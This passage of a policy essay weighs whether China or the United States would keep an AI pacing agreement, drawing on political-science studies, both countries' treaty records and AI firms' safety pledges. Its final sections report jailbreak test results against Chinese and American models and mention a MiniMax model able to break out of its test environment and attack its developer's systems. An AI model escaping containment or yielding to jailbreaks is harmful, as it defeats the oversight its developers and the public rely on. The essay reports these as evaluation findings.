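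Anthropic has a financial motive, since it would probably make more money if Chinese competitors had fewer chips. But a motive to say something doesn't make it false. An insurance salesman may be right that a house could burn down, though his motive affects how much his saying so should count as evidence.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much a profit motive can weaken a warning. Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that a Chinese lead would be very dangerous. A disinterested expert would warn of the danger 90% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't, so the expert's warning should raise the probability to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1), or 90%. A company that profits from the warning might issue it 95% of the time if the danger were real and 80% of the time if it weren't, so its warning should raise the probability only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.8), or about 54%. Since even the company's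 warning doesn't lower the probability, Xiao and Liu have given a reason to look for better evidence than Amodei's word, but not to think that China is safe.

The commercial motive also explains less than the critics suggest. OpenAI competes with the same Chinese models and would gain from the same restrictions, but it sells to Chinese-owned companies in Singapore, and its chief scientist called for a slowdown without mentioning China. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Communist Party, although this also made its models harder to copy. Karpf expects Amodei to revise his proposals whenever they get in Anthropic's way. That fits Anthropic's decision to take Gulf investment, but not its refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms. The refusal risked a government ban, so a cynic who attributes it to publicity must think the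 publicity was worth a great deal.

A critic's motive matters more when nobody else can check the claim. The US government, which has its own interest in the matter, found that DeepSeek's model was easy to misuse. DeepSeek released the model openly, though, so other researchers can repeat the test. Outsiders can also estimate how many AI chips Huawei makes. But they can't test what the Communist Party would do with a two-year lead, and Anthropic's case for restricting China depends heavily on its answer to that question. Xiao and Liu work at Chinese institutions and were speaking to a party newspaper, so their reassurances about China need checking too.

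## Why a state's politics might affect its promises

An American negotiator could set aside every moral objection to the Communist Party and still doubt that it would keep an agreement. Defenders of a hard line on China say she should, because of the country's regime type, which is mainly a matter of whether voters can remove their leaders and whether courts and newspapers can check them. Their argument runs:

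1. A state keeps an inconvenient promise only when breaking it would cost its leaders more than it would gain them.
2. Free elections, independent courts, a free press and a strong legislature raise that cost.
3. China has none of these.
4. China's inconvenient promises are therefore less reliable than those of a state that has them.

The argument covers only inconvenient promises, because a government needs no pressure to do what it already wants to do. Its conclusion is also only comparative, so China could be less reliable than Denmark and still reliable enough for an incident hotline, which requires very little trust. A pacing agreement requires much more, so a lower estimate of China's reliability could be reason enough to reject one.

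Few people dispute premise 3. China has courts and a legislature, but both answer to the party. Scholars have argued for decades about premise 2.

### Kant and Sakharov

The idea that a state's constitution matters to its neighbours goes back at least to Immanuel Kant. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argued that lasting peace requires, among other things, that every state have a republican constitution, by which he meant representative government under law. He thought citizens would hesitate to start a war because they would have to fight in it and pay for it, while a king who treats the state as his property can declare war without giving up any of his pleasures.

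In an appendix, Kant imagines a ruler who has promised another state aid or territory and now wants to break the promise. The ruler reasons that he is two people, a sovereign who answers to nobody and an official who must look after his state, and that the official may refuse to do what the sovereign promised. Kant replies that the ruler would have to keep this policy secret, because other states would avoid him or unite against him if he announced it.

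But Kant didn't tell republics to shun other states until they reformed. One of the rules he wanted states to adopt at once forbids them to interfere by force with each other's constitutions. Another forbids wartime acts, such as sending assassins, that would make mutual confidence impossible afterwards. He evidently thought unreformed states could have some confidence in each other.

Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb before he became a dissident, set a stricter condition. In his Nobel lecture, *Peace, Progress, Human Rights*, Sakharov (1975) called disarmament and international confidence "inconceivable without an open society", where people can publish, travel and choose where to live. His wife had to read the lecture in Oslo because Moscow wouldn't let him travel. He wanted international groups to inspect disarmament, and thought this would require more openness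 at home. A country whose physicists can emigrate and talk to reporters will find it hard to hide a weapons programme.

The lecture names China and the Soviet Union as the two "hostile, totalitarian empires". It also lists AI, described as "systems for imitating intellectual processes", among the research that humanity shouldn't give up, but Sakharov warns that such work could be exceptionally dangerous in the hands of irresponsible officials working in secret.

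Sakharov's word "inconceivable" was too strong, since Washington and Moscow had agreed to limit their missiles three years earlier, while the Soviet Union was thoroughly closed. But Moscow didn't let American inspectors into its missile bases until after a 1987 treaty, when Mikhail Gorbachev was already loosening censorship, which fits Sakharov's view well. Sakharov also didn't advise democracies to refuse talks in the meantime. He welcomed the 1975 Helsinki agreement, which linked security to human rights, and asked for "reform, not revolution".

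### How politics at home could bind a leader

An audience cost is the penalty a leader suffers at home for going back on a public threat or promise. Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) uses the idea to model an international crisis as a contest of endurance. At every moment each leader can attack, back down or escalate, and the penalty for backing down grows as the public confrontation goes on. A leader who doesn't retreat despite facing a heavy penalty for doing so has given good evidence that he is willing to fight. Fearon expected democracies to have an advantage, since their leaders can't control how voters will punish them.

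Political scientists have extended this reasoning to credible commitments, which are promises that others have reason to believe because breaking them would hurt whoever made them. This extension also assumes that voters would find out about a broken promise and object to it. Voters can see a president back down from a threat, but they might not learn of a secret breach of an AI agreement.

Legislatures and courts can bind a leader more directly, by blocking attempts to break a promise. If Congress has written an agreement into law, a president who changes his mind needs its votes to undo it. Cowhey (1993), in *Domestic institutions and the credibility of international commitments*, compared modern great powers to medieval monarchs, who could always go back on their word, and argued that other states judge a great power's commitments partly by its domestic institutions. But other governments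 did accept Soviet and Chinese commitments, so something besides these institutions must be able to make a promise believable. Congress's power to hold a president to an agreement is also limited. The Senate has to approve a treaty, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking it, and many international agreements never go to the Senate.

A free press helps hold a state to its promises because nobody can punish a breach they don't know about. An American engineer who learned that her company was secretly breaking a pacing agreement could go to a reporter or a senator. Her Chinese counterpart would risk prison and would struggle to find a newspaper that could print the story. Secrecy also hurts a closed state that keeps its promises, since outsiders can't tell its compliance from undetected cheating.

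Elections may do less damage to a democracy's foreign promises than their frequency suggests. A new president may owe nothing to the people who wanted the last one's policy, and Trump rescinded Biden's order on AI. But in a 2009 study of military alliances from the interwar years and the Cold War, Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel found a different pattern. They recorded whether each new leader drew support from different social groups than the previous one, and whether the state then broke an alliance early. A change of supporters made a breach more likely in non-democracies but not in democracies. However, an alliance is easier to keep when both main parties support it, and an AI agreement with China might not have that support.

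### When a leader cheats

A small model puts these mechanisms together. Suppose that secret cheating would bring a leader a benefit B. With probability q someone exposes it, and the leader then pays a penalty a at home and suffers foreign retaliation R. The expected cost of cheating is q(a + R), so the leader cheats when:

B > q(a + R)

A free press raises q, and elections, courts and legislatures can raise a. The invented figures below illustrate the rule, with B = 10 and R = 6 in every row. The last column gives the minimum retaliation that would deter cheating, B/q − a.

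| State | q | a | Expected cost of cheating | Result | R needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.8 | 8 | 11.2 | Complies | 4.5 |
| Closed | 0.3 | 3 | 2.7 | Cheats | 30.3 |
| Open, but voters reward the breach | 0.8 | −4 | 1.6 | Cheats | 16.5 |
| Closed, but easy to observe | 0.8 | 3 | 7.2 | Cheats | 9.5 |
| Closed, but with a strict party elite | 0.3 | 8 | 4.2 | Cheats | 25.3 |

The open and closed states in the top two rows behave as the argument predicts. But on these numbers, exposure matters much more than punishment at home, because the chance of exposure (q) multiplies both that punishment (a) and the retaliation from abroad (R). Making the closed state as easy to observe as the open one cuts the retaliation needed from 30.3 to 9.5, while giving it an elite that punishes a breach as severely as voters would cuts it only to 25.3. Inspection could raise q without a change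 of regime.

Chinese negotiators might focus most on the case where voters reward a breach. The penalty at home depends on what voters want, and American voters may not want their president to keep promises to Beijing. Yeung and Xu's experiment suggests that warnings about China can harden the views of voters in both parties. If newspapers caught a president breaking a pacing agreement with China, the president might lose some voters but gain more. A free American press would still expose the breach, but exposure deters a leader only if it leads to a penalty at home or abroad.

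The model covers cheating, or breaking an agreement in secret while claiming to comply. Everyone can see a state leave openly, so q is 1 with or without a free press. The gain from leaving is also usually smaller, because the other side can stop complying the same day. An open state that no longer wants a pacing agreement is therefore more likely to leave than to cheat, which at least gives its partner a warning.

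### Whether democracies make better allies

Military alliances are the most direct test of premise 2, because a war shows whether an ally keeps its word when doing so is hard. Leeds (2003) found in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* that states did what their alliances required about 75% of the time in wars between 1816 and 1944. In her statistical analysis, non-democracies broke their alliances more often than democracies, as the argument predicts. Great powers also broke theirs more often, and so did states whose strength or political institutions had changed since they signed. The finding about great powers is as much a reason to doubt American promises as Chinese ones.

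A year later, Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004) came to the opposite conclusion in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*. Alliances between democracies tend to last, but the researchers thought duration was a poor measure of reliability, so they tested whether states intervened when an ally was at war. Democracies did so less reliably than other states. Gartzke and Gleditsch suggest that this is partly because governments change, and partly because organised interests have an advantage over a public for whom following foreign policy takes a lot of effort.

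Scholars disagree about how often states honour their alliances. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, extended the data to 2003 and found a rate of 50% overall, 66% before 1945 and 22% afterwards. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, put the rate at about two-thirds over two centuries. They show that the rate depends heavily on coding rules, and that a few closely related cases account for the low rate among multilateral alliances since 1945.

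The sample also leaves out alliances that deterred an attack because, as the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) points out, researchers can test an alliance only if war comes. Most of these studies also count an ally that sends weapons and money but doesn't join the fighting as having broken its promise.

Geography may explain part of the disagreement about democracies. Many of them are in regions like Western Europe, where neighbours have settled their borders and seldom call on their allies. Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Why Democracies Aren’t More Reliable Alliance Partners*, report that democracies were no more reliable than other states once they took account of how dangerous each state's surroundings were. Allies of every kind broke their commitments more often in riskier settings, as France did when it abandoned Czechoslovakia in 1938. The comparison is loose, because an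 alliance commits a state to fight while a pacing agreement commits it to hold back. But a pacing agreement would also have to survive in a tense setting, and if Nieman and Gibler are right, that tension threatens it more than either country's political system does.

### The trouble with mixed pairs

The United States and China would be a mixed pair, one democracy and one autocracy. In *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation*, Leeds (1999) used a game-theoretic model in which domestic institutions affect how credibly leaders can commit themselves, how well they can withstand the consequences of a failed policy, and how easily they can adjust when circumstances change. The model predicts that pairs of democracies and pairs of autocracies will both cooperate more readily than mixed pairs. Leeds found support for both predictions in COPDAB, a databank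 of reported dealings between states from 1948 to 1978.

A mismatch between two states' political systems seems to make cooperation harder. An autocrat can drop a failing agreement with little harm to himself and can survive his partner doing the same. A democratic leader can't get out so easily, and so has more to fear from a partner who can. The prediction about autocracies is hard to reconcile with the view that a closed state's promises are simply worth less, because that view implies that two closed states should cooperate worst of all.

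This evidence is limited because a record of friendly dealings doesn't show whether either side kept a difficult promise, and because many autocracies of the period belonged to the same Cold War bloc, which gave them other reasons to cooperate.

Trade researchers have had a similar dispute. Mansfield, Milner and Rosendorff argued in 2000 that two democracies will agree on lower trade barriers than a democracy and an autocracy will. Dai (2002) re-examined their analysis in *Political Regimes and International Trade* and found that the result depends on what the decision-makers want as well as on their institutions. The same is probably true of AI, so a Chinese leader who feared losing control of it might be a better partner than an American president who didn't.

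### Party elites as an audience

*Autocratic Audience Costs* (Weeks, 2008) argues that most dictators depend on colleagues who could remove them, and that this can discourage them from backing down on threats, as elections can in a democracy, if three conditions hold. The colleagues must be able to act together without the leader catching them first. They must think worse of a leader who makes a threat and backs down than of one who never made it. Foreigners must also be able to see that the leader is at risk of removal.

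The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev met these conditions. His colleagues removed him in 1964 after securing the support of the KGB, which he didn't personally control, and nearly all of them kept their jobs. Western newspapers had been reporting for years that his hold on power was insecure.

Weeks tested the idea on 1,582 disputes between 1946 and 1999 in which one state threatened or used force against another. If a threat is credible, the target should be less likely to respond with military action. She estimated that likelihood with a logistic regression that accounted for military power, distance, alliances and the issue in dispute. The estimated likelihood was about 27% against stable democracies and about the same against single-party states. It was 37% against military regimes, 44% against new democracies and 48% against personalist regimes, where one man controls the security forces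 and appointments. The results were similar when she excluded China, the Soviet Union and other states that were involved in many disputes.

In 2012, Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser criticised the data behind this line of research. They showed that the usual collections of disputes contain few explicit threats, and that a target which doesn't fight back hasn't necessarily given in. They instead used a dataset of about 200 threats made between 1918 and 2001 to force a state to do something, and recorded whether the target complied. Democracies' threats succeeded no more often than other states' threats, which weakens the claim that democracies have an advantage. Their criticism of the data also weakens Weeks's evidence that single-party states are as credible as democracies, since she used one of those collections.

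Threats are an imperfect guide to promises. In the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev's government lied to Washington about the missiles it was sending, but the domestic criticism Weeks cites was for removing them. Party colleagues who punish a leader for retreating may be content with a deception, especially one they approved. In the model, they would push *a* below zero for cheating on an AI agreement, as hawkish voters might in America. Weeks lists the credibility of treaty promises as a subject for future research.

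In 2014, Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez used records of dealings between states from 1990 to 2004 and found that single-party states cooperated more than personalist ones. They argue that this is because leaders in single-party states answer to more people, find it harder to change policy suddenly and operate more openly. Like the 1999 study of mixed pairs, theirs measures cooperation in general and doesn't show which states kept promises that were hard to keep. But it supports Weeks's point that counting all autocracies as one type hides large differences between them.

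### The rule of law and promises states meant to keep

Monetary law allows a cleaner test because the promise is specific and breaches are public. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) can accept Article VIII of its rules, which commits them not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, followed IMF members over about three decades and found that those that had accepted it were less likely to restrict such payments.

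Her companion article, *The Legalization of International Monetary Affairs* (2000), reports that governments complied more where the rule of law was strong at home. Simmons suggests that countries known for protecting property want to keep that reputation. Democracy by itself was not linked to higher compliance, so of the institutions in premise 2, courts may matter more than elections. Governments were also more likely to keep the commitment if their neighbours did.

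However, states choose which promises to make, and this can make a treaty look more effective than it is. In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 50 already plan to leave payments unrestricted, so they sign a treaty requiring it, and 90% of them comply. The other 50 don't sign, and only 40% of them leave payments unrestricted. Signing seems to raise compliance by 50 percentage points, though the treaty hasn't changed any country's behaviour.

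In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), von Stein thought something like this had happened with Article VIII. She re-examined Simmons's case with a statistical method that allows for influences on signing that can't be measured directly, such as a government's private intentions. Most of the treaty's apparent effect disappeared. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can both attract states that already mean to comply and constrain them later. They also objected to the strong assumptions behind von Stein's method, and found that selection explained little of the difference between the two sets of results.

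Selection may make democracies in particular look more reliable than they are. If their leaders expect voters to punish a broken promise, they will avoid promises they might have to break, and their record will look good partly because they promised less. The reason for a good record needn't concern a partner who only wants to know whether a promise will be kept, but it matters when the next promise is harder to keep. The American and Chinese governments probably meant to keep humans involved in military decisions before their presidents agreed on it in November, so Beijing's compliance would be weak evidence that it would slow its AI companies when it didn't want to.

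### Where China under Xi falls

If personal rule makes an autocracy less credible, the argument depends partly on how far Xi Jinping rules alone. Weeks classifies regimes using a checklist by the political scientist Barbara Geddes. A state counts as single-party if, among other things, the party controls access to high office and none of the leader's relatives holds a very high post. It counts as personalist if the leader personally controls the security forces and high office depends on his favour.

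China has features of both. The party still decides who rises, and Xi's relatives don't hold the top posts. But the legislature abolished the limit on presidential terms in 2018. In 2022 Xi took a third term as party leader and promoted former subordinates to the top leadership, among them Li Qiang, now premier. Xi also chairs the commissions in charge of the army and of national security. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, one of the army's highest commanders. Weeks says foreigners can use repeated purges to judge whether a leader has to tolerate rivals, though purges may also mean that he fears them.

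Weeks counts regimes that mix personalist and single-party features as personalist. By that rule, China under Xi would belong with the states whose threats met resistance 48% of the time. Her data stop in 1999, after two decades in which Deng Xiaoping and then Jiang Zemin led China and shared more power with colleagues than Mao Zedong had or Xi does. Evidence that single-party states can be credible is therefore less reassuring about China now than it would have been 25 years ago.

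Xi's position might help an agreement in other ways. No legislature can refuse to approve what he signs, and a leader who expects to rule for years has more to gain from a deal whose benefits come slowly. However, he is 73 and has no obvious successor, so an agreement that depends on his personal authority may not outlast him.

Xi does have one audience outside the party, the nationalist public. Jessica Chen Weiss argued in *Powerful Patriots* (2014) that Beijing sometimes allows nationalist protests to show foreigners that backing down would be dangerous at home. That can make a Chinese threat more believable. Nationalist pressure probably makes a Chinese promise to keep a pacing agreement less believable, because nationalists would be angrier if Xi accepted second place in AI than if he secretly broke a promise to the Americans.

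### If American institutions weaken

The same reasoning applies to the United States, so Beijing has reason to watch American politics closely. In the invented example, the open state complied by a narrow margin. If the chance of exposure fell from 0.8 to 0.7, the expected loss from exposure would be 9.8, slightly less than the benefit of 10 from cheating, and the state's leader would cheat. A democracy's promises could therefore lose value even if it remained a democracy.

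In Weeks's estimates, new democracies did almost as badly as personalist regimes. She argues that this is because foreigners can't tell whether a country will follow its official rules until someone has tested them. Established democracies in decline may raise a similar doubt, though she didn't study them. If a president defied a court order, other governments would have to guess whether courts could still hold him to an agreement.

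Recent American evidence is mixed. The August ruling in Anthropic's favour showed that a court was still willing to check the executive, as premise 2 requires. But the government had already punished Anthropic for criticising it, and an appeals court later let a parallel measure stand. Another developer that saw this might hesitate to reveal that its government was breaking an AI agreement, which would lower q.

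An American president who wanted Beijing to believe a promise about AI could ask Congress to write it into law, so that a successor would need Congress to undo it. Xi Jinping could have a law passed too, but the party could change it at any time. To make his promise more believable, he would have to let outsiders see more of what Chinese developers do.

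## How China and the United States have kept their agreements

The studies of alliances and threats compare hundreds of states, but a negotiator who wants an AI agreement with China or the United States deals with one government. Both countries have long records of keeping and breaking promises.

### Leaving and cheating

An agreement can fail because one side leaves openly or because it cheats in secret, and the two call for different safeguards. Under a pacing agreement, the damage from either depends mainly on how long the other side keeps holding back. Suppose both countries agree to develop AI at half speed. If China secretly runs at full speed and nobody notices for 18 months, it gains nine months on the United States. If it leaves openly and American developers need two months to return to full speed, it gains one month. If it has to give two months' notice, during which the Americans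 can prepare, it gains nothing.

Inspection therefore protects against cheating but does little to protect either side if the other withdraws. Notice periods help with withdrawal, and so does exchanging concessions in small steps, so that neither side has given up everything before the other leaves.

Democracies also break agreements. In 1962 the United States, China, North Vietnam and other countries promised to respect the neutrality of Laos. North Vietnam kept thousands of soldiers there, and the CIA secretly armed and paid a local force to fight them. American reporters and a Senate inquiry exposed much of this, but only at the end of the decade.

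A government may breach an agreement openly, without withdrawing from it, and insist that the agreement, properly read, allows what it did. Inspectors can't settle that kind of dispute because nobody disagrees about the facts. Precise wording or a judge whom both sides accept might settle it.

### Six Chinese promises

In the Joint Declaration of 1984, a treaty with Britain, China promised that Hong Kong would keep its own courts and its freedoms of speech, press and assembly for 50 years after the handover in 1997. For most of two decades it largely did so. After mass protests in 2019, Beijing bypassed the city's legislature to impose a national security law, and set up a security office whose agents Hong Kong's courts can't try for what they do on duty. In 2021 it cut the directly elected seats in the legislature from 35 out of 70 to 20 out of 90. Britain declared China in continuing breach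 of the treaty. Beijing answers that national security was always its own responsibility and that Britain has no right to supervise the city. It has a point about elections, because the treaty never promised universal suffrage. Its case for the security office is weaker, since the treaty left public order to Hong Kong's own government. The evidence is all in published laws, but the treaty created no court to rule on whether China broke it.

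When China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001, it promised to cut tariffs, open service industries, report its subsidies and stop making foreign companies hand over technology in return for permission to invest. By its own figures, it cut its average tariff from 15.3% in 2001 to 9.8% in 2010, as agreed. It opened services much more slowly. It was supposed to open electronic payments by 2006, lost a WTO case about them in 2012, and let American Express start processing domestic card payments only in 2020. It didn't report provincial subsidies until 2016. American officials say it still presses companies for technology in private. Beijing denies this, and few companies will testify, because they want to keep doing business in China. But China usually gives ground when other members sue. James Bacchus, Simon Lester and Huan Zhu of the Cato Institute, a free-market think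 tank, found in 2018 that it had moved towards opening its market in all but one of 22 completed disputes.

The clearest accusation of cheating concerns hacking. In September 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its own companies. The deal did not cover spying for national security. The security company FireEye reported the next year that break-ins by suspected Chinese groups had fallen from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than 10. However, the decline had begun in 2014, before the agreement. By late 2018 American officials were saying that China had resumed stealing trade secrets, and prosecutors charged two men they linked to China's security ministry. China denied the accusations. No court has tested those charges, and outsiders have to rely largely on security companies and American intelligence for evidence.

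China has openly defied a ruling on the South China Sea. It accepted binding arbitration of many maritime disputes when it ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996. In July 2016 a tribunal ruled for the Philippines that China's claim to historic rights over most of the sea had no legal basis. China called the award void and has continued to block Philippine ships, often on camera. It argues that the case was really about sovereignty and sea boundaries, which the tribunal had no power to decide, but the tribunal had already considered and rejected that argument. The political scientist Graham Allison predicted China's response before the award, arguing that great powers don't obey such rulings. The United States has never ratified the convention, and it ignored the International Court of Justice in 1986 when the court ruled against its support for rebels in Nicaragua.

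In the trade deal of January 2020, China promised to buy $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics calculated from trade statistics that it bought 57% of the total it had promised, and none of the extra $200 billion. The pandemic and the grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX explain part of the shortfall, and Bown thought the targets unrealistic from the start. China did better on the deal's 57 technical promises about farm imports. American officials said in October 2020 that it had carried out at least 50 of them.

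China has also promised not to test nuclear weapons. It held its last acknowledged test in July 1996 and signed the test ban treaty that September. Neither China nor the United States, which last tested in 1992, has ratified the treaty. In February 2026 the American official Thomas DiNanno accused China of secretly setting off a small nuclear explosion in June 2020 and muffling it. The organisation that monitors the treaty said its network had recorded nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. But the network reliably detects only explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, so it could have missed a smaller one. Nobody disputes that China has held no large tests for 30 years.

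### Five American promises

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide missile defences. In 1985 the Reagan administration tried to reinterpret it to allow tests in space, and Congress resisted by limiting funding for them. Congress did not stop President George W. Bush from leaving the treaty altogether. In December 2001 he gave the required six months' notice, saying that America needed protection from states such as North Korea. The withdrawal was legal, and Russia, which objected, had advance warning.

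The US exit from the Iran nuclear deal did more harm to the other side. Under the deal, signed in 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work and the United States lifted sanctions. Before most of the sanctions ended, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. International inspectors repeatedly found Iran within the main limits, apart from two small overruns on heavy water that it corrected. Trump left the deal in May 2018 and brought the sanctions back. He thought the limits expired too soon and objected that the deal didn't cover Iran's missiles, but these were objections to the terms, which Iran had kept. Trump could leave by himself because Obama had not sent the deal to the Senate as a treaty. Iran began exceeding the limits a year after the US exit.

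The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Obama in 2016, left under Trump in 2020, rejoined under Biden in 2021 and left again under Trump in January 2026. Both exits followed the agreement's rules. Obama had set a target of cutting emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025, which the agreement didn't make legally binding. Emissions in 2024 were about 20% below the 2005 level. The United States paid $2 billion of the $3 billion Obama pledged to a climate fund for poorer countries.

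The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 involved both alleged cheating and a withdrawal. It banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. From 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. The evidence came from secret intelligence, but NATO's members endorsed the conclusion. Russia denied the accusation and said that American launchers in Romania could also fire banned missiles. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 and, 16 days later, tested a missile of the type it had banned. American officials also wanted to leave because China, which had never joined the treaty, had built many such missiles.

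On trade, the United States has mostly stayed in the WTO and broken its rules openly. It has changed many of its policies after losing cases, but it paid Brazil hundreds of millions of dollars to keep subsidising cotton. It complained that the WTO's appeal judges were exceeding their powers, and blocked new appointments until their court stopped working in December 2019. The next year a WTO panel ruled against Trump's tariffs on China, and the United States appealed to the court it had disabled, which froze the case. When another panel ruled against American steel tariffs in 2022, the Biden administration said that the WTO had no authority to judge American national security. The Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's later tariffs in February 2026, but it did so because Congress hadn't authorised them. American courts enforce American law, which may not include a president's promises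 to other countries.

### What AI developers promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining at what threshold it would consider a risk intolerable and how it would stay below that threshold. The law firm Freshfields notes that the companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. They were to publish the details before a summit in France in early 2025.

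Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework when METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, counted them in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A companion list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names the others. Nine of the 11 American signatories had published one, but none of the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, now called Z.ai) had. France's Mistral hadn't either, and only one of the two signatories from the United Arab Emirates had.

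The American companies clearly did better, but some had less to change. According to METR, developers began publishing such policies in September 2023, so in Seoul they were partly promising what they already did. Von Stein raised the same selection problem about the IMF's rules.

In December 2024, most big Chinese developers signed a separate set of safety commitments, organised by an industry alliance under the guidance of China's industry ministry. The 17 signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Singer (2025) compared these commitments with the Seoul ones in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. Both cover testing models for severe threats, being open about their limitations and setting up safety teams. The Chinese commitments have more on data security and open-source models, whereas the Seoul commitments centre on thresholds that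 a company must not cross. A company can keep the Chinese commitments without ever having to hold back a model. Singer adds that earlier pledges from the same alliance turned into regulation, so the Chinese commitments may eventually bind companies more firmly than the Seoul ones.

The industry alliance expanded the commitments slightly in July 2025. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* points out that DeepSeek was missing from the second round, though that may mean little if the round was mainly a plan for future work.

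The broadest recent audit is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. Seven experts, one of them based in Beijing, graded nine developers on evidence gathered up to 3 June.

| Developer | Country | Overall grade | Signed in Seoul | Framework published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | Yes | Yes |
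| OpenAI | United States | C | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | United States | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | D− | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | No | No |
| xAI | United States | F | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | China | F | No | No |
| Mistral | France | F | Yes | No |

Publishing a framework evidently doesn't make a company safe. Z.ai had no framework and still scored higher than xAI, which had one. The reviewers found that xAI's framework had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

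The leading American companies have also backed away from their most demanding promises. According to the reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as the erosion of a voluntary system that no government has yet replaced. For some of the companies, whether they pause now depends on what competitors do. They rewrote their policies in public, so this resembles leaving an agreement more than cheating on it. Still, competition seems to have weakened Anthropic's own commitments, much as Anthropic warned a close race would.

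Chinese practice has moved the other way since the audit. In August Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its model GLM-5.3. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reported that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, called this the first time a Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. The Global Times article *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that around the start of December DeepSeek published a policy with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. MiniMax held back some abilities of its new model M4 from the public version. The Global Times is a party newspaper and wants to show Chinese companies as responsible, but DeepSeek's policy is on its website, so outsiders can check whether the company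 follows it.

### How safe the models are

Anthropic's two figures on Chinese developers (3 of 13 publishing safety results, and 94% compliance with malicious requests against 8%) are accurate but limited. The first counts companies, while a newer count covers individual models. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 releases by nine Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026 and found published safety results for 31, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine of those 31 had results by launch day. The companies may have tested other models privately, and the total includes many releases from years when AI could do much less harm. SemiAnalysis's count also has no American figure for comparison.

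The 94% comes from tests by NIST, the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology. R1-0528 was the most secure of the DeepSeek models tested, but it came out in May 2025, and one company can't represent a country. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that the testers ran DeepSeek's models on their own machines, without any filters that DeepSeek might add to its online service. The result is therefore better evidence about what a criminal could download than about how careful DeepSeek is with its own users.

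NIST's testing centre, CAISI, got a more mixed result a year later. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safeguards). The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, and none of the public attacks for hijacking an AI agent worked on it. However, it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit without an openly malicious purpose, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. These safeguards were weak for a fairly powerful model, whose hacking ability CAISI judged similar to that of an Anthropic model released four months earlier.

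Chinese developers differ greatly from one another. When the testing company Holistic AI tried to jailbreak a range of models, MiniMax's M2 and Claude resisted every attempt, while one of Alibaba's Qwen models resisted only 32%, according to TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge*. Concordia AI's monitoring supports the view that the leading American developers were ahead in 2025. Its *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that only the Claude and GPT families always scored above 80 on its safeguard tests. This finding is more credible because Concordia AI is based in Beijing and has no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic. By May 2026, its *AI Safety in China* was reporting that safeguards against misuse were improving while protection against loss of control had stagnated.

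Jailbreak tests measure whether a model obeys people who want to misuse it, but they are weak evidence of whether it stays under its developer's control. The most serious known failures of control are American, above all the hacking by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. In January, users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced an estimated three million sexualised images of women and children within days, according to *Rogue agents, shelved models and calls to slow down* (2026). Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok.

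The American companies have the most capable models and disclose more, so a longer list of incidents doesn't necessarily mean they are less careful. MiniMax has now said M4 could break out of its test environment and attack the company's own systems. Chinese developers may have had other incidents that outsiders haven't heard about. China's official testers don't reveal much more. *ChinAI #351* describes how a government think tank found high risks in Chinese models but mostly didn't name the models.

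### Judging Beijing by its safety failures

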